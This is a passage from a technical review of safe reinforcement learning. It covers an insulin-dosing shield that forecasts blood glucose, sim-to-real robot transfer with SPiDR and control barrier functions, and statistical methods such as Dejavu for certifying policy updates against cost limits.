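Training on a single patient is also a severe test. A developer with ten virtual patients would normally train on several, much as Safety Gym varies the layout in every episode. Kwon and colleagues used one patient to represent scarce patient data, which is a fair case to study. But the drop they found is an estimate for policies trained without variety, and policies trained on many patients might show a much smaller drop.

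None of this contradicts the algorithms' guarantees, which apply only to the environment that supplied the training data, here a single patient.

### A shield that forecasts blood glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, without retraining any of the policies. The shield relies on a neural network that predicts a patient's glucose up to two hours ahead. The network has learned a small set of typical glucose responses, and it makes forecasts using the mixture of these that best fits the patient's recent readings. It can therefore adapt to a new patient without anyone measuring that patient's metabolism.

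At each step, the shield does one of the following:

- If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it forces the patient to take carbohydrate and blocks all insulin.
- If glucose is 80 or above, it takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely, combines each with every possible meal size and forecasts the result. It penalizes any combination whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold.
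- If glucose is between 60 and 80, it makes no forecast and leaves the decision to the policy.

The gains were largest for type 2 diabetes with a pump. On unseen patients, the shield raised time in range from 78.8% to 93.0% for PPO-Lagrangian and from 81.5% to 95.1% for CPO. With the shield, both policies did better on average on unseen patients than they had on their training patients without it. In type 1 diabetes, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 8.1.

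A simpler shield shows why forecasting is useful. It used fixed rules like those in some commercial insulin pumps, such as suspending insulin when glucose is low and falling. For PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 diabetes, these rules cut the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5%, but they raised the rate of high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and reduced time in range by more than five points. Because insulin and food take time to act, each correction based on the present reading tended to overshoot and trigger another in the opposite direction.

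### Where the shield falls short

The forecasting shield helped some groups less than others. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, it made glucose more variable for three of the eight algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, even though time in range improved. Swings in glucose are a health risk in their own right. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the emergency carbohydrate causes the swings because it raises glucose abruptly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They consider the swings acceptable if they help avoid a dangerous low.

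The largest gain in that group, 11.8 points for CRPO, is also uncertain because it may come from a single training run. The reported spread across seeds is exactly zero on every measure, and three independent runs would almost never agree that closely.

Kwon and colleagues also prove a theorem about the shield. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays above 70 + ε, then glucose stays above the danger line of 70 for that period with probability at least 1 − α. This follows because, when the error bound holds, glucose is at most ε below the forecast, and the forecast is more than ε above 70.

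The shield in the experiments differs from the one in the theorem in several ways.

It penalizes the actions it rejects rather than blocking them. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the score that the policy gives them, and the policy then draws an action at random according to the adjusted scores. Suppose the policy would pick a dangerous dose with probability 90% and a safe one with probability 10%. With a penalty of 5, it would still pick the dangerous dose 5.7% of the time, and with a penalty of 15, about 3 times in a million. Kwon and colleagues chose the penalty for each algorithm by its performance on validation data, so the strength of the protection varies.

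The shield forecasts the effects of only the doses that the policy rates most highly. When it penalizes those doses, the policy becomes more likely to choose one whose effects the shield has not forecast.

**The shield's margin is too small for many patients.** It uses ε = 10 mg/dL, about twice the typical forecasting error in the paper's main test of the network. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL in children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of the nine cohorts. These averages include errors in both directions, and only overestimates can violate the theorem's condition. But the condition probably fails often where the average error is three times the margin. The paper gives no value for α.

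The shield makes no forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because Kwon and colleagues found that forecasts in this range made it overreact to noise. The range includes the clinical limit of 70, so the predictive check is off when glucose crosses that limit. An appendix lists a separate rule that discourages large doses at 70 and above, which would give some protection in the upper half of the range.

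The measured gains still count despite these differences, and they are large for some algorithms. But the differences mean that the theorem adds little to the experimental evidence for the shield.

The experiment also has limits. Its policies know the time and size of the next scheduled meal, and in the main tests the patients follow every recommendation that passes the simulator's safety rules. Kwon and colleagues also tested simulated patients who accept only half of the recommendations. The shielded CPO policy's time in range fell only from 83.4% to 80.8%, which is encouraging, but they tried four penalties for this test and reported whichever gave the highest time in range, so the result is biased somewhat upward. At full acceptance in the same test, CPO's average gain over no shield was only 3.5 points, compared with 7.8 in the main results.

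### What a changed simulator can refute

A single failure is enough to refute the general claim that a policy is safe for new patients if it met its safety limit in training. Seven algorithms met the standards on one patient and missed them on nine others. These failures count as evidence even if the simulator is inaccurate in some details, as long as its patients vary in ways that real patients do, such as in insulin sensitivity.

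The numerical results transfer less well. To make the task challenging, Kwon and colleagues doubled the rate at which simulated type 1 patients absorb carbohydrate and reduced their sensitivity to insulin. Real patients might be easier to treat, so a ten-point drop in the simulator does not predict a ten-point drop in a clinic. Testing under a change harsher than anything in the real environment can even lead researchers to reject a policy that would have worked.

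A pass would have been harder to interpret. If a policy had been safe for all nine unseen patients in a cohort, and those nine were a random sample, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the policy is unsafe for fewer than 28% of patients from the same simulator. Testing thousands of virtual patients without a failure would reduce that figure to nearly zero, but it would still apply only to patients who follow the simulator's equations.

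Real patients also get infections, forget to report a snack and sleep on their glucose sensors. Kwon and colleagues write that unannounced meals and acute stress could make the shield's forecasts wrong. A developer can add each of these to the simulator once someone has thought of it, and each addition makes a passing result more convincing. Anything nobody has thought of is missing from both the training and the test, and only data from the real environment can reveal it.

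## Trials on physical robots

Some researchers have trained policies in simulation, run them on physical robots without further training ("zero-shot" transfer), and measured harm as well as task performance. These trials are few and small, but they show that a policy can stay within its safety limit in simulation and exceed it on a physical robot.

### Training across many simulators

Engineers who train robots in simulation usually use domain randomization, which changes physical parameters such as friction, mass and motor strength between simulated runs. They train the policy to do well on average across all these versions of the simulator, hoping that the real robot resembles one of them.

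*MonoRace* (2026) estimates its racing drone's parameters from high-speed flight data, then varies each one by a set percentage around the estimate. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) keeps the ranges narrow at first and widens them in the last phase of training.

Domain randomization can understate a policy's cost on a real robot, partly because it averages the cost across simulated environments. Suppose a policy with a cost limit of 25 trains on ten simulated floors. Its cost is 10 on nine of them and 130 on the slipperiest, so the average is 22 and the policy meets the limit. If the real floor is like the slipperiest one, the real cost is more than five times the limit.

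The other reason is that all the simulators can be wrong in the same direction. *SPiDR*, the method for safe transfer from the first section, comes with a small example. An agent makes one choice between two actions. Each leads either to a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state with neither. With one possible choice of numbers, the chances of reaching the costly state are:

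| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every simulator | 55% | 50% |
| Reality | 60% | 55% |

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 54.45, the best policy in simulation always takes action 1. Its cost is exactly 54.45 in simulation but 59.4 in reality. Action 2 would have been safe, but training with more simulators of the same kind would never produce a policy that chooses it.

### A penalty where simulators disagree

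SPiDR keeps domain randomization and changes only the cost. At each simulated step, it does the following:

1. It gives the current state and action to a group of simulators with different parameters. In the developers' tests, groups of eight or more were enough to keep the cost within the limit.
2. It measures how much the predicted next states differ, by adding up the variances of all the state variables. Call the result v.
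3. It adds λv to the cost of the step, where λ is a fixed weight.

Any constrained-learning method can then train the policy, applying the original limit to the enlarged cost. The policy learns to avoid actions whose results are hard to predict. For a simulated pole on a cart, v is largest when the pole is nearly upright, where a small difference determines which way it falls.

The theory behind the penalty is a relative of the simulation lemma:

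real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1−γ) × W

L is the rate at which the expected future cost can change as the state changes. W is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, or roughly how far the predictions would have to move to match reality. Unlike total variation, it is always small when the simulator's errors are small. If a simulator always puts a robot exactly 1 centimetre from its true position, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 metres. With γ = 0.99 and L = 2 per metre, the real cost is then at most about 2 above the simulated cost. However, L can be much larger where a centimetre separates a near miss from a crash.

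The safety theorem in *SPiDR* assumes that, for every state and action, the penalty is at least γL/(1−γ) times the largest distance between any of the simulators and reality. The penalized cost in simulation is then at least as high as the real cost, so a policy that keeps the penalized cost within the limit also keeps the real cost within it.

Because the distance between the simulators and reality is unknown, SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute. A second theorem gives conditions under which this is justified. It assumes that reality is close to the average of the randomized simulators, and that their predictions always differ by some minimum amount. Without that minimum, simulators that all had the same error would give identical predictions, and the penalty would be zero. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, and its correction terms grow with that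 number. For 1,000 states and eight simulators, they exceed the largest possible distance between two states, which makes the bound uninformative. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomization all require at least a finite set of actions, while most robots take continuous commands.

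The three-state example also shows that the substitute is crude, because v measures the spread of sampled next states and so includes ordinary randomness as disagreement. In the example, v is 0.2475 for the dangerous action and 0.25 for the safe one, so it does not indicate which is worse.

The case for SPiDR therefore rests mainly on experiments. One tests the hardest situation, where every training simulator omits the same thing. The developers trained a simulated race car without modelling the forces between tyres and road, then tested it in a simulator that included them. Of four methods, only SPiDR stayed within the limit, probably because its penalty makes the car drive more slowly. Slower driving helps against many errors, including ones that the training simulators do not contain.

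### A model race car and a four-legged robot

*SPiDR* also reports trials on two real machines. A remote-controlled car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The cost of a collision grew with the car's kinetic energy. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot the size of a dog, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit, because extreme joint positions can make the legs hit each other.

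The developers ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. On both robots, plain domain randomization stayed within the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the hardware, while SPiDR stayed within the limit in both settings. The Go1 results showed the same pattern with a different underlying learning algorithm.

Safety did not reduce task performance. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than plain domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target. On the Go1, task performance fell by a similar amount for both methods between simulation and reality. Measuring only task performance would have suggested that both transferred equally well.

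SPiDR completed all of its trials on the Go1 without a fall, while RAMU, a rival method, followed the commands in only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest. But RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings, and SPiDR's developers acknowledge that RAMU might transfer better with domain randomization. The 12% figure is therefore poor evidence about RAMU's approach to risk.

They also tried two simpler remedies. Widening the range of a throttle parameter in simulation, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, did not make plain domain randomization safe. Training the real car's policy with a stricter limit reduced the cost but did not bring it within the original limit. Even with a training limit of zero, the algorithm found no policy that met it. A stricter limit also requires the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty concentrates it where predictions differ.

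These results are good evidence that domain randomization alone can fail to ensure safety. They are weaker evidence that SPiDR is reliable, since a robot with a substantial risk of falling could still complete ten runs without a fall.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

The weight λ determines how cautious the policy is, but the theory does not give its value. SPiDR first chooses a range in which the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost. It then starts with the largest value in that range on the real robot and lowers λ until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first deployment is safe if the starting value is large enough. SPiDR says engineers can judge this from their knowledge of the simulator, but that judgment requires estimating the same unknown model error that the theorem needed.

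In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) tested SPiDR on a navigation task from Safety Gym. In unfamiliar simulated environments, SPiDR's average cost was 11.2 against a limit of 10, while plain domain randomization's was 35.9. SPiDR earned about half as much reward as domain randomization, and Han and Feng report that it can make the agent stop altogether. These results are at most a mild warning about SPiDR, because Han and Feng were comparing it with their own method and it exceeded the limit by less than the reported spread of 1.65.

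The method uses data collected after deployment to estimate which environment the agent is in, and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. Its average cost was 8.9, and its reward was slightly higher than SPiDR's. Its guarantee assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the randomized simulators, so it does not cover hazards that the simulators omit.

A cautious policy can also serve as a fallback while another policy learns on the real machine. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As (who also led the work on SPiDR) and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm that checks each action before the machine takes it. The algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost if the fallback takes over after that action. If the sum reaches the limit, the fallback takes over immediately. They prove that this keeps the expected cost within the limit with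 high probability throughout learning, but they assume that the fallback is already safe on the real machine.

### A humanoid without its safety filter

SPiDR changes what the policy pays for during training. Control barrier functions, by contrast, restrict what it may do.

Like the barrier certificates used in formal verification, a barrier function h separates safe states, where it is zero or positive, from unsafe ones, where it is negative. For a robot near a pillar, h could be the gap between them. It is a *control* barrier function if the robot always has an action that keeps h from falling too fast. The usual condition is:

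rate of change of h ≥ −αh

If α is 2 per second, the robot may approach the pillar at up to 2 metres per second from a metre away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. The permitted speed shrinks to zero as the gap does, so the robot never hits the pillar. A safety filter enforces the condition by changing each proposed action as little as possible. If the policy's proposed action would drive the robot at the pillar at 1 metre per second from 10 centimetres away, the filter reduces that speed to 0.2 metres per second and leaves any sideways movement unchanged.

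Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use such a filter during training and remove it before deployment. In simulation, the filter corrects unsafe actions, and the policy loses reward whenever a correction is necessary. The aim is for the policy to learn to make safe proposals by itself. They tested the idea on a simple simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, in 1,000 random layouts:

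| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Removing the filter from the fully trained policy increased its failures from 1.0% to 7.3%. The policy trained with only the filter did worse without it than a policy that had never had one, presumably because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections.

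The reward penalty seems to account for most of the safety that remains, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be chance. But when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the combined method succeeded in 91.7% of layouts and the reward penalty alone in 87.6%, so training with the filter did help there.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have driven it into them. It also climbed indoor and outdoor stairs, including steps 30 centimetres high where a policy without the barrier terms stumbled. Yang and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran or how often the robot failed, so readers cannot compare the G1's safety with the 7.3% in simulation.

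Without the filter, nothing checks the policy's actions. The filter's guarantee was already limited, because for obstacle avoidance it treats the humanoid as a point whose velocity can be set directly, and it needs to know where the obstacles are. Yang and colleagues argue that noisy position estimates make run-time filters hard to use on real robots, while a policy can learn to cope with noise. But an imperfect filter can still prevent some of the policy's mistakes, and theirs is a single formula that takes almost no computing time. In their simulation, training with the filter and keeping it at run time was the safest option.

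### Whether simulated results predict real ones

Researchers test how well a simulator predicts reality by running the same policies in both and comparing the scores. *PolaRiS* (2025) did this for robot manipulation, using six real environments and a simulated copy of each. It ran each policy 20 times in each real environment and 50 times in each simulated copy.

The usual summary is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if they have no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation does the same for the policies' ranks. A third measure, mean maximum rank violation, reflects how serious the ranking errors are. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, it takes the largest real-world score difference between each policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over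 all policies. Swapping policies with real success rates of 30% and 80% therefore counts much more than swapping policies with rates of 60% and 62%.

Recent coefficients are high:

- *RoboWorld* (2026), which replaces the physics simulator with a neural network, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 across eight policies.
- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 and 0.98 for picking up objects, using the results of 752 real tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real runs.
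- *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four types of policy on three tasks.

Most of these policies control robot arms and learned from human demonstrations, and the scores measure task success. The results show that simulators have become useful for comparing policies. A high correlation does not establish that a policy meets a cost limit, however, because the limit is an absolute number. A simulator that always reported half the true cost would have a correlation of 1 but would approve policies with up to twice the permitted cost. Real simulators can have similar errors. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was generally 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, although the simulator preserved the comparison between policies. Underestimating success is the more cautious error, but overestimating it by the same amount would leave the correlation just as high.

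Rare accidents are even harder to predict. An accident that happens in one run out of 1,000 will almost never appear in 20 real runs. Most policies would then have a recorded accident rate of zero, and if all of them did, the correlation between simulated and real accident rates could not be calculated. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation can be unstable when real success rates are similar. The same problem could affect comparisons of nearly safe policies, since their accident rates are all similar.

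Accidents can also have different causes from ordinary failures. A robot arm's success at picking up a cup depends on factors present in every run, such as the grip and the camera angle, so developers notice and correct errors in simulating them. An accident may depend on a worn cable or a person reaching across the table, which the simulator may not include at all. A faster policy could therefore have the highest success rate both in simulation and on the physical robot, but have the highest accident rate only on the physical robot.

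Even for ordinary success, a simulator can match real robots on average without matching them on individual runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that a real run and a simulated run from the same starting position may correlate poorly. Its remedy is to average 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions, which gives a better estimate of the success rate but does not identify which run goes wrong.

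### How accurate a simulator has to be

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, argues in *Reticulating Splines* (2026) that "no one knows" how accurate a simulation needs to be. More detail does not always help. He mentions a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model worked as well as a more accurate one. But two systems that behave almost identically on their own can behave completely differently once a controller acts on them. A model therefore has to be accurate in certain respects, and engineers usually cannot tell in advance which ones.

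A simulator's accuracy cannot be judged without knowing the policy, and the policy does not exist until after training. Suppose a controller measures how far a robot has drifted sideways and corrects the whole error at each step. In a simulator without delay, an error of 1 centimetre disappears after one step. If measurements on the real robot are one step old, the controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone, and the robot's position repeatedly cycles through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1 centimetres. The simulator omits the delay in both cases, but a controller that corrects only half the measured error still settles down on the real robot.

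Recht also doubts that randomization solves the problem, since it is unclear which distribution of friction coefficients is right. A system that looks stable when each error is considered separately can be unstable when errors combine.

Walking controllers trained in simulation now routinely work on real robots without further training, which is the best argument against too much pessimism. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, trained a walking policy on thousands of simulated robots with different physical parameters. It reports in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that ten real robots walked using the same neural network with no individual adjustment. A fast control loop on each robot compensates for errors in the simulator's model of the motors. The company publishes no failure rates and acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to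 work only on the simulated robots.

The two views are compatible. In walking, feedback can make up for a crude simulator, and Recht claims only that engineers have to try it to find out. He describes a cycle that also occurs with other robots, in which engineers deploy a policy, see what goes wrong, add it to the simulator and train again. *MonoRace* describes adding a penalty for abrupt motor commands after an early policy overheated the drone's motors. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* describes a penalty on hard braking at the knees. Without it, policies exploit the way the simulator limits motor torque and then trigger the real robot's overcurrent protection. This process makes robots more reliable over time, but it is not an acceptable way to discover a failure that injures someone.

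## Statistical tests of a policy before and during deployment

SPiDR's four-legged robot completed ten runs without a fall. A short calculation shows that this is weak evidence about falls in regular use, and gives the number of further runs needed.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

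p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten runs without a fall are therefore compatible with a robot that falls in a quarter of its runs. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, most studies of robot policies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials. The statistical model checking in *SMC-ES* uses the same formula at 99% confidence, but its thousands of trials are simulated and take very few resources to run.

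For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, and the same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a machine fails less than once per million hours, its makers need about three million hours without a failure. Running continuously, one machine would take about 342 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about four months.

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 test runs if none fails and 473 if one does. If the engineers retrain the policy after a failure, they have a new policy and, strictly speaking, must start counting test runs again from zero.

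The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and come from the conditions in which the machine will work. Suppose a robot falls only on wet floors, and the floor is wet on one day in twenty. If the engineers do all 300 runs on the same day, they have a 95% chance of picking a dry day and seeing no falls, because the 300 runs sample the floor's condition only once. If they test in a laboratory where the floor is never wet, they won't find the problem however many runs they do.

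### Judging a new policy from the old one's records

All these runs have to use the new policy, so testers must expose people or equipment to it hundreds of times before they know whether it is safe. Importance weighting avoids this by estimating the new policy's results from records of the old policy's runs.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle passes two corners per run and takes each either fast or slowly. The old policy chooses "fast" half of the time and the new one 80% of the time. The engineers have records of 1,000 runs of the old policy:

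| Speeds at the two corners | Chance under old policy | Chance under new policy | Weight | Recorded runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast | 25% | 64% | 2.56 | 250 | 50 |
| fast, slow | 25% | 16% | 0.64 | 250 | 10 |
| slow, fast | 25% | 16% | 0.64 | 250 | 10 |
| slow, slow | 25% | 4% | 0.16 | 250 | 0 |

Each run's weight is its chance under the new policy divided by its chance under the old one. The old policy had a collision in 70 of 1,000 runs, or 7%. Of those 70 runs, 50 have a weight of 2.56 and 20 have a weight of 0.64. The weighted count is 50 × 2.56 + 20 × 0.64 = 140.8, so the estimated collision rate for the new policy is 14.1%. If the limit is 10%, the engineers can reject the new policy without running it.

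They need only the probabilities with which each policy chooses its actions, and no model of the tyres or the shelves, because the records already reflect the effects of both.

The old policy must also have tried, at least occasionally, everything that the new one might do. If it always took corners slowly, its records contain nothing about fast ones. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) point out in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that such gaps make the estimate too low. Underestimating reward is cautious, but underestimating cost makes the new policy look safer than it is. Many controllers in use always choose the same action in the same state, so engineers must add some randomness to them before collecting records that can be used this way.

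### Why long tasks defeat the weights

The weight of a run is a product with one factor per step. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a 100-step run, the run's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so it counts as much as thousands of others. A cautious bound therefore has to allow for the possibility that a run like this, with a collision in it, has not occurred yet.

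The estimate itself, however, is usually too low. The weights average 1 over all the runs the old policy could produce, so if a few are enormous, most are tiny. Suppose the vehicle passes 100 corners instead of two. A typical recorded run has about 50 fast corners and 50 slow ones, so its weight is about 1.6⁵⁰ × 0.4⁵⁰, or 0.0000000002. The new policy would typically take 80 corners fast, but the old policy takes that many fast only about once in two billion runs. With 1,000 records, the estimated collision rate would very probably be close to 0, however dangerous the new policy is.

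*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reduces the problem by combining the weights with a learned model of the task. In its experiment with a simulated car climbing a hill, policies that differed much from the old one could not pass the test with plain importance weighting. With the combined method, policies that differed more could pass, and safety was about the same. The method is still limited because the old records contain few runs like those the new policy would produce.

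### A safety test for each update

Thomas and colleagues turned importance weighting into a rule for replacing a policy, called high-confidence policy improvement. The user sets a minimum performance and an allowed error probability δ, such as 5%. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find one promising candidate.
2. It uses the other four fifths to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
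3. It returns the candidate if the bound is at or above the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy can stay in place.

The split matters for the same reason that Hashimoto and colleagues certify each safe set with fresh data. If the algorithm tested two bad policies on all the data, with a 5% chance of wrongly approving each, the chance of approving at least one could be as high as 10%, and a real search involves far more than two policies.

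The amount of data the test needs depends on the confidence bound. One version makes no assumptions about how the weighted results are distributed. On artificial data with a similarly skewed distribution, it was much more cautious than necessary, making no errors in 100,000 repetitions although its settings allowed an error rate of 5%. A second version estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Its error rate stayed around the intended 5%, but that is not guaranteed for every distribution, so Thomas and colleagues call the resulting algorithm "semi-safe". They demonstrated the approach on a four-by-four grid, the hill-climbing car and a digital marketing problem with a large company's data.

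This test sets a minimum level for performance. According to Tangri and Calliess, Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and others introduced in 2019, extend the test to general constraints, so a user can also test for a specific kind of harm.

The guarantee weakens as updates accumulate. The 2015 paper stated that the error probability over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The true risk may be lower, but it could still be as high as 64% if the rounds were independent.

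### Dejavu: one error budget for every update

A company that updates its robots every month needs a guarantee that doesn't run out. Tangri and Calliess designed their method, Dejavu, to provide one:

1. Train a candidate in a simulator, starting from the current policy and penalizing large departures from it. Then freeze the candidate.
2. Run the current policy in the deployed environment and record what happens.
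3. Use importance weighting to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost in that environment.
4. Deploy the candidate if the bound, plus an allowance for costs beyond the end of the recorded runs, is within the cost limit. If not, collect more runs and test again. After a fixed amount of data, or earlier if success looks unlikely, drop the candidate and train another.

The candidate policy does not act in the deployed environment until it has passed the test, so collecting the data adds no risk. The penalty in the first step keeps the weights near 1. Dejavu also weights each cost only by the choices made up to that moment, since later choices cannot have caused it. In the experiments, it capped every weight at about 2.7.

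The confidence bound comes from an imaginary series of bets. Suppose costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the limit is 0.5. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets before each run that the weighted cost will be below the limit. At one permitted stake, each run multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + (0.5 − weighted cost). If the candidate's expected cost is at or above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If the money reaches 20 dollars, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the expected cost is below the limit. With a weighted cost of 0.2 in every run, the money passes 20 dollars after 12 runs, because 1.3¹² is about 23.

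The 1-in-20 chance covers the whole series of bets, so the engineers can check the result after every run and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Doing the same with an ordinary 95% confidence interval would raise the error rate well above 5%, because every check is another chance for a lucky result.

Tangri and Calliess apply the same idea to the series of updates. They fix a total error probability for the lifetime of the system and divide it among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays within the total, even over an unlimited number of updates.

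A test with a very small error allowance needs more data, so whenever Dejavu deploys a candidate, it passes that test's share of the error budget on to the next test. If the candidate was safe, the test made no error and its share is still unused. If the candidate was unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and later tests cannot make it fail again. In an unbroken series of successful updates, the allowance for each test settles at about 65% of the total budget instead of shrinking towards zero. When a candidate fails its test, Dejavu reuses the recorded runs to test the next one, with part of the budget reserved for this purpose.

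The guarantee holds even if the simulator is bad, but a bad simulator wastes data by producing candidates that fail or barely pass. Halving the gap between a candidate's expected cost and the limit can quadruple the number of runs needed to approve it.

### Three tasks and twenty seeds

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, using a second, altered simulator as the deployed environment. The first task penalizes a running robot for exceeding 3.21 metres per second. In the second, a robot must reach a goal without entering any of 16 hazard zones. The third is a version of the icy grid in which the agent's chosen move succeeds half the time in the training simulator but only 30% to 40% of the time in the deployed one. The error budget was 10%, of which 2.5% covered the possibility that the starting policy was unsafe. Each method ran its series of updates with 20 random seeds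 per task.

| Method | Source of new policies | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | training in the deployed environment | often exceeded the cost limit | highest |
| Dejavu | simulator | met its lifetime guarantee | highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | simulator | safe on all three tasks | lower than Dejavu |
| High-confidence policy improvement | records from the deployed environment | safe on all three tasks | barely improved |

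The comparison is useful but somewhat uneven. SPiDR used no data from the deployed environment in the reported runs, while Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million steps on the running task, or about 9,600 full-length runs. But SPiDR's penalty had to suit each task, and Tangri and Calliess chose it by running several values in the deployed environment, without counting those trials. For high-confidence policy improvement, they used the strict confidence bound, which the method's developers describe as overly conservative. A semi-safe version might have improved faster, with a weaker guarantee.

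Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm a 10% error budget by experiment. Even if none of the 20 series on a task had contained an unsafe policy, the formula for clean records would give an upper bound of 14%. Confidence in the guarantee therefore has to come mainly from the proof, which depends on its assumptions.

### What Dejavu assumes

Dejavu requires a safe starting policy. Engineers can use the same betting method to check that the policy is safe, but they have to run it first. Dejavu provides no way to start with a new kind of machine that has no trusted controller.

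The proof also assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. Capping a weight that does removes some of the candidate's cost from the estimate, making the candidate look safer than it is. Uncapped weights average exactly 1. With the cap, the average was 0.98 on the icy grid, 0.92 on the hazard task and 0.80 on the running task, so the assumption did not hold exactly on any of them and the theorem does not strictly apply. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step of the running task, the bound that Tangri and Calliess derive for this error would allow the estimate to be too low by as much as 20, when the cost limit is 5. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the lost weight builds up during a run and discounting gives the early steps the most influence. Dejavu also met its guarantee when they measured the deployed policies' costs directly.

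Tangri and Calliess assume that every run is independent, starts from the same distribution of conditions and follows the same dynamics. They acknowledge that many real systems operate continuously, without resets, and change over time. Thomas and colleagues make a similar assumption and warn that their guarantees are only approximate if it is false. They note that companies often retrain advertising policies daily because customers' behaviour changes.

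The experiments did little to test these assumptions. A simulator with fixed dynamics and clean resets stood in for the deployed environment, so the results show that Dejavu can handle an inaccurate training model, but not that it works on a physical machine.

### Watching for change after deployment

Once a policy is in use, engineers can bet in the other direction to detect a change. Suppose a policy should fail in at most 1% of runs. The gambler now bets on failure, so each failure multiplies the money by 5 and each success multiplies it by 0.96. If the failure rate is 1% or lower, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. If wear has raised the rate to 5%, the money reaches 20 dollars after between 70 and 110 runs on average.

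By then, about four or five failures will have occurred. That is acceptable if a failure means a dropped parcel, but not if it means an injury. The gambler also loses money during a long period without failures, which delays the alarm when the change comes. Engineers can restart the bets at intervals, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Simulating the dangerous cases on purpose

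Ordinary random sampling is a slow way to find rare, serious failures, even in simulation. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives an example from structural engineering with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. All thirty repeated simulations found at least one failure only when each used 256,000 samples, the largest size tested, and even then they found fewer than four failures each on average.

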